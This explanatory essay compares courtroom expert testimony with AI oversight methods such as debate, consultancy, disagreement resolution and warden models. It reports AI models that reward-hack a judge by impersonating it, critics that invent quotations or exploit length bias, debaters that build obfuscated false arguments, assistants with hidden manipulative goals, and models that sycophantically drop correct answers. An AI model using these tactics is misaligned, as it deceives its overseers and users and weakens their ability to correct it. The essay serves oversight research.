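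General doubt is a poor substitute for the ability to tell good studies from bad. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that jurors would believe 70% of good studies and 70% of bad ones. An opposing expert who taught them to recognise flaws might reduce belief in the bad studies to 30% and leave belief in the good ones at 70%. An expert who only made them sceptical might reduce both to 50%.

| Effect of the opposing expert | Mistakes if half the studies are good | Mistakes if 80% are good |
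|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 38% |
| Jurors recognise flaws | 30% | 30% |
| Jurors doubt everything | 50% | 50% |

General scepticism reduces mistakes only if most of the studies that reach the jury are bad. Otherwise it leaves the number of mistakes unchanged or increases it. It also favours the side without the burden of proof, because a plaintiff will probably lose if the jury doubts both sides' experts equally.

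Neutral experts can also make jurors more sceptical without helping them tell strong evidence from weak, as the court-appointed expert did in Penrod and Cutler's eyewitness experiment. This is therefore a risk whenever an expert warns jurors about evidence they don't know how to assess.

### When the listener can check

Kovera's exceptions suggest what an opposing expert needs to do differently. In one experiment, jurors became better at judging the evidence when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration that went through the study's flaws one at a time and showed how each undermined the conclusion.

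In another study, a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors notice a missing control group through cross-examination. Similar questioning didn't help them with a test that gave inconsistent results or one that didn't measure what it was supposed to. A missing control group is probably easier to explain, because anyone can see why a study of men who saw the material needs a comparison with men who didn't.

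Kovera also testifies as an expert on eyewitnesses, and once persuaded a judge to let her use slides to explain why it matters how many police line-ups contain the guilty person. Suppose witnesses pick out the suspect half the time when the suspect is guilty and 5% of the time when the suspect is innocent. If 80 of 100 line-ups contain a guilty suspect, witnesses will identify 40 guilty suspects and one innocent one. If only 20 do, they will identify 10 guilty suspects and four innocent ones, so more than a quarter of the identifications will be wrong. When the expert sets out the numbers, a juror can follow the reasoning instead of having to take the expert's word for it.

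The maths listeners had the same advantage on easy problems, where an adviser could point to something they could check themselves. Competing experts are most likely to help when one of them knows or suspects what is wrong with the other's case and can show it with evidence a non-expert can check. A judge who can't say how a study should have allowed for smoking may still understand a graph in which the extra cancers disappear once the researchers compare smokers only with smokers. If neither expert can offer such evidence, the judge may learn little from hearing both beyond the fact that they disagree.

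## Debate and consultancy as ways to oversee AI

A court can refuse to hear a dishonest expert again but can't change how the expert thinks, whereas AI developers can change how a model thinks by training it. They score its answers to many questions and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores often come from people, or from another AI model standing in for them. A scorer who can't tell true answers from plausible false ones will reward both. Debate is a proposed remedy, and researchers use consultancy to represent what might happen without debate.

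### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a debating game. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each plays to maximize its chance of winning. After training, developers can use the system without holding a debate, because it should have learned to give answers that would hold up in one.

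Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport problem, and neither system has to list every advantage of each place.

Irving and colleagues based their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win debates should tell the truth. They left it to experiments to show where the claim holds. Defenders of cross-examination make much the same assumption about human experts.

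Mathematics provides a case where it does hold. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. The first system states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the second system points to that half. The first system then splits it in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an impossibly long time.

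### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Perfect players have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, the second system has to identify which half is wrong, and a real system may be unable to do so.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes this problem in tests where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer without knowing which steps were wrong. The honest debater was then like an expert who doubts a long chain of estimates but can't name the faulty one. A dishonest debater can express the same general doubt about a long, correct argument, so the two cases look much the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano called the flawed arguments "obfuscated arguments".

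Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has found the two factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than X and none larger. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

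Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a theoretical reply, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, so it no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that part. If a 20-step argument contains one error that neither system can locate, the estimator can give every step a 95% chance of being true, and the prover cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong.

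They proved that an honest system can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A correct argument that collapses if any one of hundreds of steps fails may not meet this condition. The reply is therefore better at protecting a judge from accepting obfuscated arguments than at helping the judge recognise a long, fragile argument that is correct.

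### Consultancy and its variants

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy to find out what an opposing debater adds. The experimenters assign the consultant one of two possible answers, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one. The judge sees both answers, exchanges messages with the consultant, and then chooses. This represents the worst case of training on human approval, in which a model will defend a false answer as hard as a true one.

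In Irving's proposal the debaters choose their own answers, but most experiments have assigned them. Researchers now use several versions of both procedures.

| Procedure | Who chooses the answer | What the judge hears |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The judge | Nothing from the AI |
| Consultancy | The experimenters, who assign the wrong answer half the time | One side |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | One side |
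| Debate | The experimenters, who assign opposite answers | Both sides |
| Open debate | One debater chooses, and the other must oppose it | Both sides |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer writes an answer | The answer and a critic's opinion of it |

### The first experiments

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the text and could show the judges short, verified quotations. When the debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When the AI model GPT-4 took their place, judges' accuracy did not differ between debates and consultancies.

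*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it.

In both experiments the judge couldn't see the text, so a debater could win by quoting a passage that the other side had left out. Economists expect opposed parties to reveal the facts in this situation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it clearly beat direct answering only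 when the judge couldn't see the source text, and even then a judge who read the text did better.

### Why the baseline matters

Debate can easily outperform consultancy when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always believes the consultant would score only 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. If a judge scores 80% after debates, debate does 30 points better than the first kind of consultancy but 10 points worse than open consultancy.

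Judges' accuracy can also be a poor guide to which procedure to use for training. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges accepted open consultants' answers equally often whether the answers were right or wrong. The gullible judge in the example is right 90% of the time only because the model is. If developers used that judge's verdicts as a reward, the model would receive full reward for every answer, and the reward would not push it to correct the 10% it gets wrong.

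Now suppose that an opponent's objections lead the judge to accept 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 81.5%, but the model is then rewarded more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Open debate shifted judges in this direction in Kenton's experiments, where they did slightly worse when the first debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

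Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, saw a similar pattern with people. Participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and knew it was right more often than not. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers, which didn't improve their accuracy overall but did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also point out that when Fabien Roger coined the term "open consultancy" in 2024, he meant a model trained to convince its judge. Most later experiments, including theirs, have used models without that training, which are probably easier to beat.

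Debate sometimes beats open consultancy, the harder baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared open consultancy with proposer-critic debate on programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. The critic was free to agree with the answer. Each pairing matched a stronger model with a weaker judge, and the score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect in any pairing. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako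 and Goyal) also reports gains in maths for the three pairings in which debate helped.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Kovera's finding that jurors learned from an opposing expert when they could follow each flaw themselves.

Open consultancy is also closer to how people use chatbots every day. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that anyone who questions a chatbot about its answer is in a consultancy. They show mathematically how checks can partly replace an opponent. For example, a standard test for whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly catches a wrong result at least half the time, however the model defends it. Five independent tests would therefore miss a wrong result at most about 3% of the time. But the method needs a check with a known error rate, and nobody has one for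 an opinion about what caused a patient's cancer.

### The largest recent test with people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they paired ten true statements with ten false ones. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. Neither the debaters nor the judges had a hidden text to quote.

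The 507 participants, recruited online, were not experts in these subjects. About half began with a correct general belief, such as that supersonic airliners once existed, and half with a false one. In the main debate and consultancy groups, each person chose one of two statements, rated their confidence, went through a single debate or consultancy, and chose again. Other groups answered a second question on a related subject, or discussed the debate before giving a final answer. The consultant was also Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers assigned the side it argued.

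| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
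| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The 16-point gain after debate and the gains in the two voting rows were statistically significant. The other changes, including the small fall after consultancy, were not.

This is good evidence that people learned something from the debates, even without a hidden text, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance alone could easily produce a final nine-point difference between groups that small. The consultant also had to defend the false statement half the time, so the experiment doesn't show how debate compares with open consultancy.

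Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. About 61% of participants in the main debate group and the human discussion groups were right after the debate. The about 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, but would then have to discard most of the verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also used eight AI models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although that drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that most of these models already knew the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it. Several were also nearly as capable as the debater, which makes them a poor test of how a weak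 judge copes with a much stronger system.

### Several judges instead of one

The confidence-weighted vote gave the best result for people, but most of the improvement came from the debate. About 61% of individuals were right after the debate. A simple vote added only about one percentage point, and weighting by confidence added about four. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results by regrouping answers they had already collected.

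Discussion did not help human judges, and it could do harm when the judges were AI models. The researchers instructed some models to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. The judges with true beliefs changed their answers more often even though they had reported more confidence. Requiring a unanimous verdict reduced the accuracy of panels with a well-informed majority from 92.6% to 81.9%.

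Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, minorities with the true belief gave way 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for minorities with the false belief. Copies of one model probably find the same arguments convincing, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right. But the judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, with varied ages and backgrounds for example, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. For now, the safer design is to have judges vote separately without conferring first.

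### Turning the verdict into a reward

All of these experiments used debaters without training them. Irving had proposed training them, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did so on a small scale in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to be convincing brought no such improvement.

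In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The model in training played two roles. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it attacked one. The judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model as a solver with no critic. They used the correct answers only to monitor training.

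Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. One trick, adding comments that impersonated the judge, appeared in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the impersonation didn't develop and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

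The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Instructing the critic to accept correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it received more reward for finding fault and so learned to object to skipped steps and ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters. Giving the solver a chance to reply then made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the solver also began using capitals and accusations.

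Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions also became more accurate while the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections. A developer who only wants good solutions might tolerate a dishonest critic, but in Kenton's experiment the same model wrote both the solutions and the objections, so the training that improved its solutions also rewarded it for bluffing.

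Kenton's team then tried to train the critic to be honest, using the answer key to reward it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly. It learned to classify the solutions accurately when trained to do that directly, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. The team suspects that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. These were maths problems with definite answers. The team expects judges to have even more trouble telling sound arguments from plausible ones when a question involves values or has no agreed answer.

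## Joint discussion and neutral advisers in AI oversight, and the limits of the courtroom comparison

Consultancy with an assigned answer resembles a trial where only one side has an expert. One difference is that a lawyer usually finds an expert who sincerely holds the view that helps the case, while an AI consultant may be defending an answer it would have rejected if asked directly.

Open consultancy is closer to using a court-appointed expert. But both sides in a court case can cross-examine that expert and call witnesses in reply, while an open consultant faces only a judge who knows less than it does. The judge's own research may not make up for this. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking things up online, even when the answers were wrong.

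An open consultant is not hired for one side of a dispute, but the company that trained it has its own interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their makers' controversies. But when models from seven companies acted as judges, none showed significant partiality towards its maker.

Two recent procedures resemble concurrent evidence and the technical adviser. In the first, Disagreement Resolution, two models discuss a question and may change their answers. In the second, a model called a warden privately advises a person who is talking to a different AI system.

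| Legal design | Nearest AI procedure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One party expert | Consultancy | Experimenters assign the answer; lawyers look for an expert who already agrees |
| Opposing party experts | Debate | The debaters are often copies of one model |
| Court-appointed expert | Open consultancy | No opposing side questions the model |
| Concurrent evidence | Disagreement Resolution | Neither model has a client |
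| Technical adviser | Warden | The warden looks for manipulation instead of explaining the evidence |
| Special master or science panel | One or more models judging in place of a person | The models may share errors |
| Science court | Debate over factual statements | Kantrowitz wanted scientists as judges; in AI debate the judge is less capable than the debaters |

### Two models look for the point they dispute

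*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method borrowed from human mediation. Two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every conflict and judges which model has the better argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasons and rates its confidence. The discussion ends when the models agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model then makes the final decision, and can reject an answer even if both models agree on it.

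The aim is to find the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. In one puzzle, the task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. GPT-4o proposed 3 × 7 + 3, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed (3 + 3/7) × 7. Both expressions equal 24, but the first leaves out a 7. A judge can see this by counting the numbers, even if they could not have solved the puzzle themselves.

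Jiang and colleagues used three sets of very hard questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 academic disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects. They tested two pairs of models and kept the 620 questions on which exactly one member of a pair was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer throughout.

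| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Stronger model's first answer, for comparison* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The 13-point lead over debate is a lead over a weak baseline, because choosing at random between the two models' answers would have done as well as debate. Reading two independent explanations worked better than debate and, for the first pair, better than Disagreement Resolution too. Always following the stronger model would have done slightly better still, on average, though a real overseer might not know which model was stronger.

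The discussions did more than let the stronger model win. When Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time, judges using Disagreement Resolution were right more than half the time in nine of twelve settings. The three exceptions all involved Humanity's Last Exam. The method also helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions, but debate was about three points ahead for the stronger judges.

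### The agreement trap

Sometimes both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge, which could overrule them, accepted the agreed answer in 605. The accuracy figures imply that the agreed answer was wrong in more than a third of those cases, even though one of the models had started with the right one.

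The trap was worst for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude started with the right answer to 64% of these questions, but after the discussions the judges were right only about 38% of the time. Judges who read independent explanations were right 57% to 58% of the time, so the discussions destroyed useful information. The models' stated confidence gave little warning, because their calibration scores imply that it was usually high whether they chose the right answer or the wrong one.

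Edmond worried that experts writing a joint report might agree too easily, to end a lawsuit or protect their profession. Training on human approval can also make AI models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, even though they have no fees or colleagues to protect. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) links sycophancy to models abandoning correct answers when they disagree with each other.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model discuss difficult maths and science questions over three rounds. In some settings the copies adopted the most popular answer more than 85% of the time. Discussion was no more accurate than letting each copy revise its answer alone, and it used two to three times as much text.

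Instructions don't seem to solve the problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that telling models they would be rewarded for correct answers did not reduce switches from right to wrong. When Jiang and colleagues told one model to resist or seek agreement, accuracy on GPQA changed by less than one percentage point. Sycophancy may therefore be only part of the cause. A model can also give up a correct answer because a bad argument persuades it.

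Australian practice suggests a better safeguard. Under Western Australia's guidance, an experts' meeting is not a mediation, whereas Jiang and colleagues deliberately copied mediation. Experts also usually write separate reports before they meet, so a judge can see who changed position and ask why. A developer could likewise show the judge both original answers and require a reason for every change. They could also repeat the discussion with fresh copies of the models and treat an agreement as weak if it didn't recur.

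Jiang and colleagues assume the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They think a dishonest model would threaten debate and Disagreement Resolution about equally. But a debater must keep objecting to a false answer, while a model in Disagreement Resolution can concede. If a dishonest model persuades its partner, the judge hears no one criticize the false answer. Disagreement Resolution is therefore a poor choice for overseeing a system that may have learned to deceive its supervisor, which is the problem debate was designed to solve.

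The method Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because the person accepts a claim only after enough checks. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets all 100 requirements, but the schedule breaks one. Checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of exposing the error, whatever the model says. About 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding it. But each extra check also gives a tired person another chance to make a mistake and reject a good schedule.

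### A private adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a third model could protect people from manipulation. They recruited 120 people online and asked each to make four kinds of decision with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which business plan to present, where to invest, and which computer files to let a coding assistant open. In two of the four tasks, the assistant had a hidden goal. In the investment task, for instance, it might steer people towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

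Half of the experiment's conditions included a warden, which read the conversation and could send the person private notes. It couldn't block the assistant's messages, and the assistant couldn't see the notes. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash assistant.

Decisions matched the manipulative assistant's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks. In the hiring task it was only 19 points and not statistically significant.

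Wardens also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for manipulation. Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. If ten conversations in 1,000 are manipulative, these averages imply that a warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. The actual harm may be smaller, because some people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder offered the particular files it needed instead.

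Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with AI models in place of the people. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, or to 13.5% when the wardens were no more capable than the model they were protecting. In a smaller comparison, manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when wardens explained their concerns than when they sent only a fixed warning. This fits Kovera's experiments, in which jurors learned more from seeing how each flaw undermined a conclusion than from general criticism. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

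Like a technical adviser, a warden can mislead a decision-maker in private, where nobody can correct the mistake. If it wrongly accuses an honest assistant, the assistant never finds out. AI developers can reduce this problem more easily than courts can, because they can record every note and later show the assistant's side of the conversation to another reviewer. A developer could also let the assistant answer the accusation, though this would give a manipulative assistant another chance to persuade the decision-maker.

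### When several advisers make the same mistake

Courts can appoint three neutral experts who trained in different places and have never worked together. The earlier calculation that three neutrals will usually state a field's majority view depends on the court drawing each one independently. Human experts may share teachers and textbooks, so they don't fully meet that condition, and AI models are further from meeting it.

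Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

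When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong. Kohli estimated that a group of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes. That comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. But on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine models were again worth only about two independent votes.

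Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026) found clearly lower correlations between model families than within them (0.34 against 0.53), but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel did outperform every individual judge, unlike Kohli's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why using different models may do little to reduce shared errors. If two models each accepted 25% of the false claims they checked, and their errors were independent, about 6% of the false claims would be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share would be 13%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower it only to 11%. Improving both models so that each accepted 20% of false claims would help more, lowering the share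 to below 10% even at the higher correlation. In their tests, pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to how often both accepted a false claim.

The problem could grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A debate between two copies of one model has the same weakness. Each copy will attack the other's answer, but both may miss a false assumption they learned in training.

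### What developers can do that courts cannot

AI developers can rerun a procedure on a fresh copy of a model with one feature changed and compare the results. Carro and colleagues, for example, ran every debate twice with the order of the arguments reversed, so that neither answer benefited from its position. A court hears a case once, and the experts remember what their lawyers told them, so it cannot test whether the result would change if the defendant's expert went first.

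Developers can also check a model's answers for contradictions that a human expert would avoid. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses the error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a confident but mistaken expert would.

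Repeated testing could also provide a comparison missing from Murrie's allegiance experiment, which had no group working for the court. A developer can ask one copy of a model for its opinion without assigning it a side, tell a second that it works for the plaintiff and a third that it works for the defendant, and compare their answers. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) proposes a similar test of whether models in legal roles leave out facts that hurt their side.

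Developers' greatest advantage over courts is that they can train their advisers. Courts rely on perjury law and reputation to keep experts honest, while a developer who knows the correct answers can penalise a model's every error. But when nobody knows the answer, which is when oversight matters most, training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Human experts may also learn which arguments win, but a model can practise on the same judge thousands of times. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking during training, but Carro and colleagues consider preventing models from exploiting the judge an open challenge.

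Court procedures have been used much more for decisions that matter than AI oversight procedures such as debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight procedures in production. Almost everything known about them comes from experiments in which a wrong answer harmed nobody.

### Which legal findings carry over

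The findings that apply best to AI oversight are those about judges and juries, because they depend on what the listener can check. Students learned from competing advisers on easy maths problems, and jurors learned from experts who demonstrated a study's flaws. Similarly, the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested benefited from a critic only when they checked its objections. GPT-4o-mini also deferred, accepting agreed answers even more reliably than the judges in Cecil and Willging's survey followed their appointed experts, and in its case the researchers could count the mistakes.

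Findings about why experts are partisan carry over less well to AI models. A model doesn't depend on law firms for future work, and nobody has to search for one that already agrees with the client. Telling a model which side it represents might still affect its judgement, but developers should measure that effect instead of assuming it matches the effect found in psychologists. Richer parties' advantage in court also disappears if a developer gives both debaters the same model and the same computing budget.

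Dewatripont and Tirole's case for paying two partisans is also weaker for AI, because it rests on the difficulty of paying one neutral person to search on both sides. A developer can instruct one copy of a model to search for evidence on both sides, and can reward useful evidence for each side separately when it can be verified. Opposing roles may still produce a better search, but they are no longer needed to solve the payment problem.

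Shin's argument about silence fails for a different reason, because it depends on one party being more likely than the other to find proof. Two copies of a model that search the same documents may be equally likely to find proof when their side is right, and then silence isn't evidence for either side. Giving one copy records that the other can't see would restore the difference, but the judge would have to know which copy had them.
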